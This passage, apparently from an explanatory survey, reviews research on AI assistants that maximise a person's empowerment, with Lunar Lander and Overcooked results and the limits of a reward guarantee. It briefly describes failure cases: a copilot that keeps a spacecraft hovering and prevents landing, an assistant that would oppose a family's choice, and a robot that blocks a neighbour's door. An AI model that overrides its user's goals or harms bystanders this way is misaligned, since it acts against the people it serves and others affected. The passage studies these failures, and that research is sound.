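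In another test of empowerment, 20 people played Lunar Lander with an automatic copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Exact empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so the copilot estimated it by simulating ten random action sequences and measuring how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% when its training ignored empowerment (p < 0.0001). The copilot made the spacecraft more stable, which made it easier to steer. With too much weight on empowerment, however, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented it from landing.

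This shortcut works poorly in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces it with a learned estimate of how strongly the person's current action influences later states. The estimate reflects how the person behaves, so the assistant favors options they might use. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated person scored 91 points with the new assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with the earlier method.

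The paper also proves that high empowerment guarantees a certain average reward over a long enough horizon. But the proof assumes that people's reward functions follow a uniform distribution, which is itself a prior over goals. The assistant can act without this assumption, but the guarantee depends on it. Even with the assumption, the guarantee doesn't protect each person individually, unlike the limits on refused offers, which do. The experiments involved no real people.

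People do not always want more options. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of vacation. An assistant that valued only their options would oppose the decision. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that assisting one user can also reduce a bystander's control over their surroundings. For example, a robot that counts only one person's empowerment would increase it by clearing that person's path, even if it stacked the boxes outside a neighbor's door.
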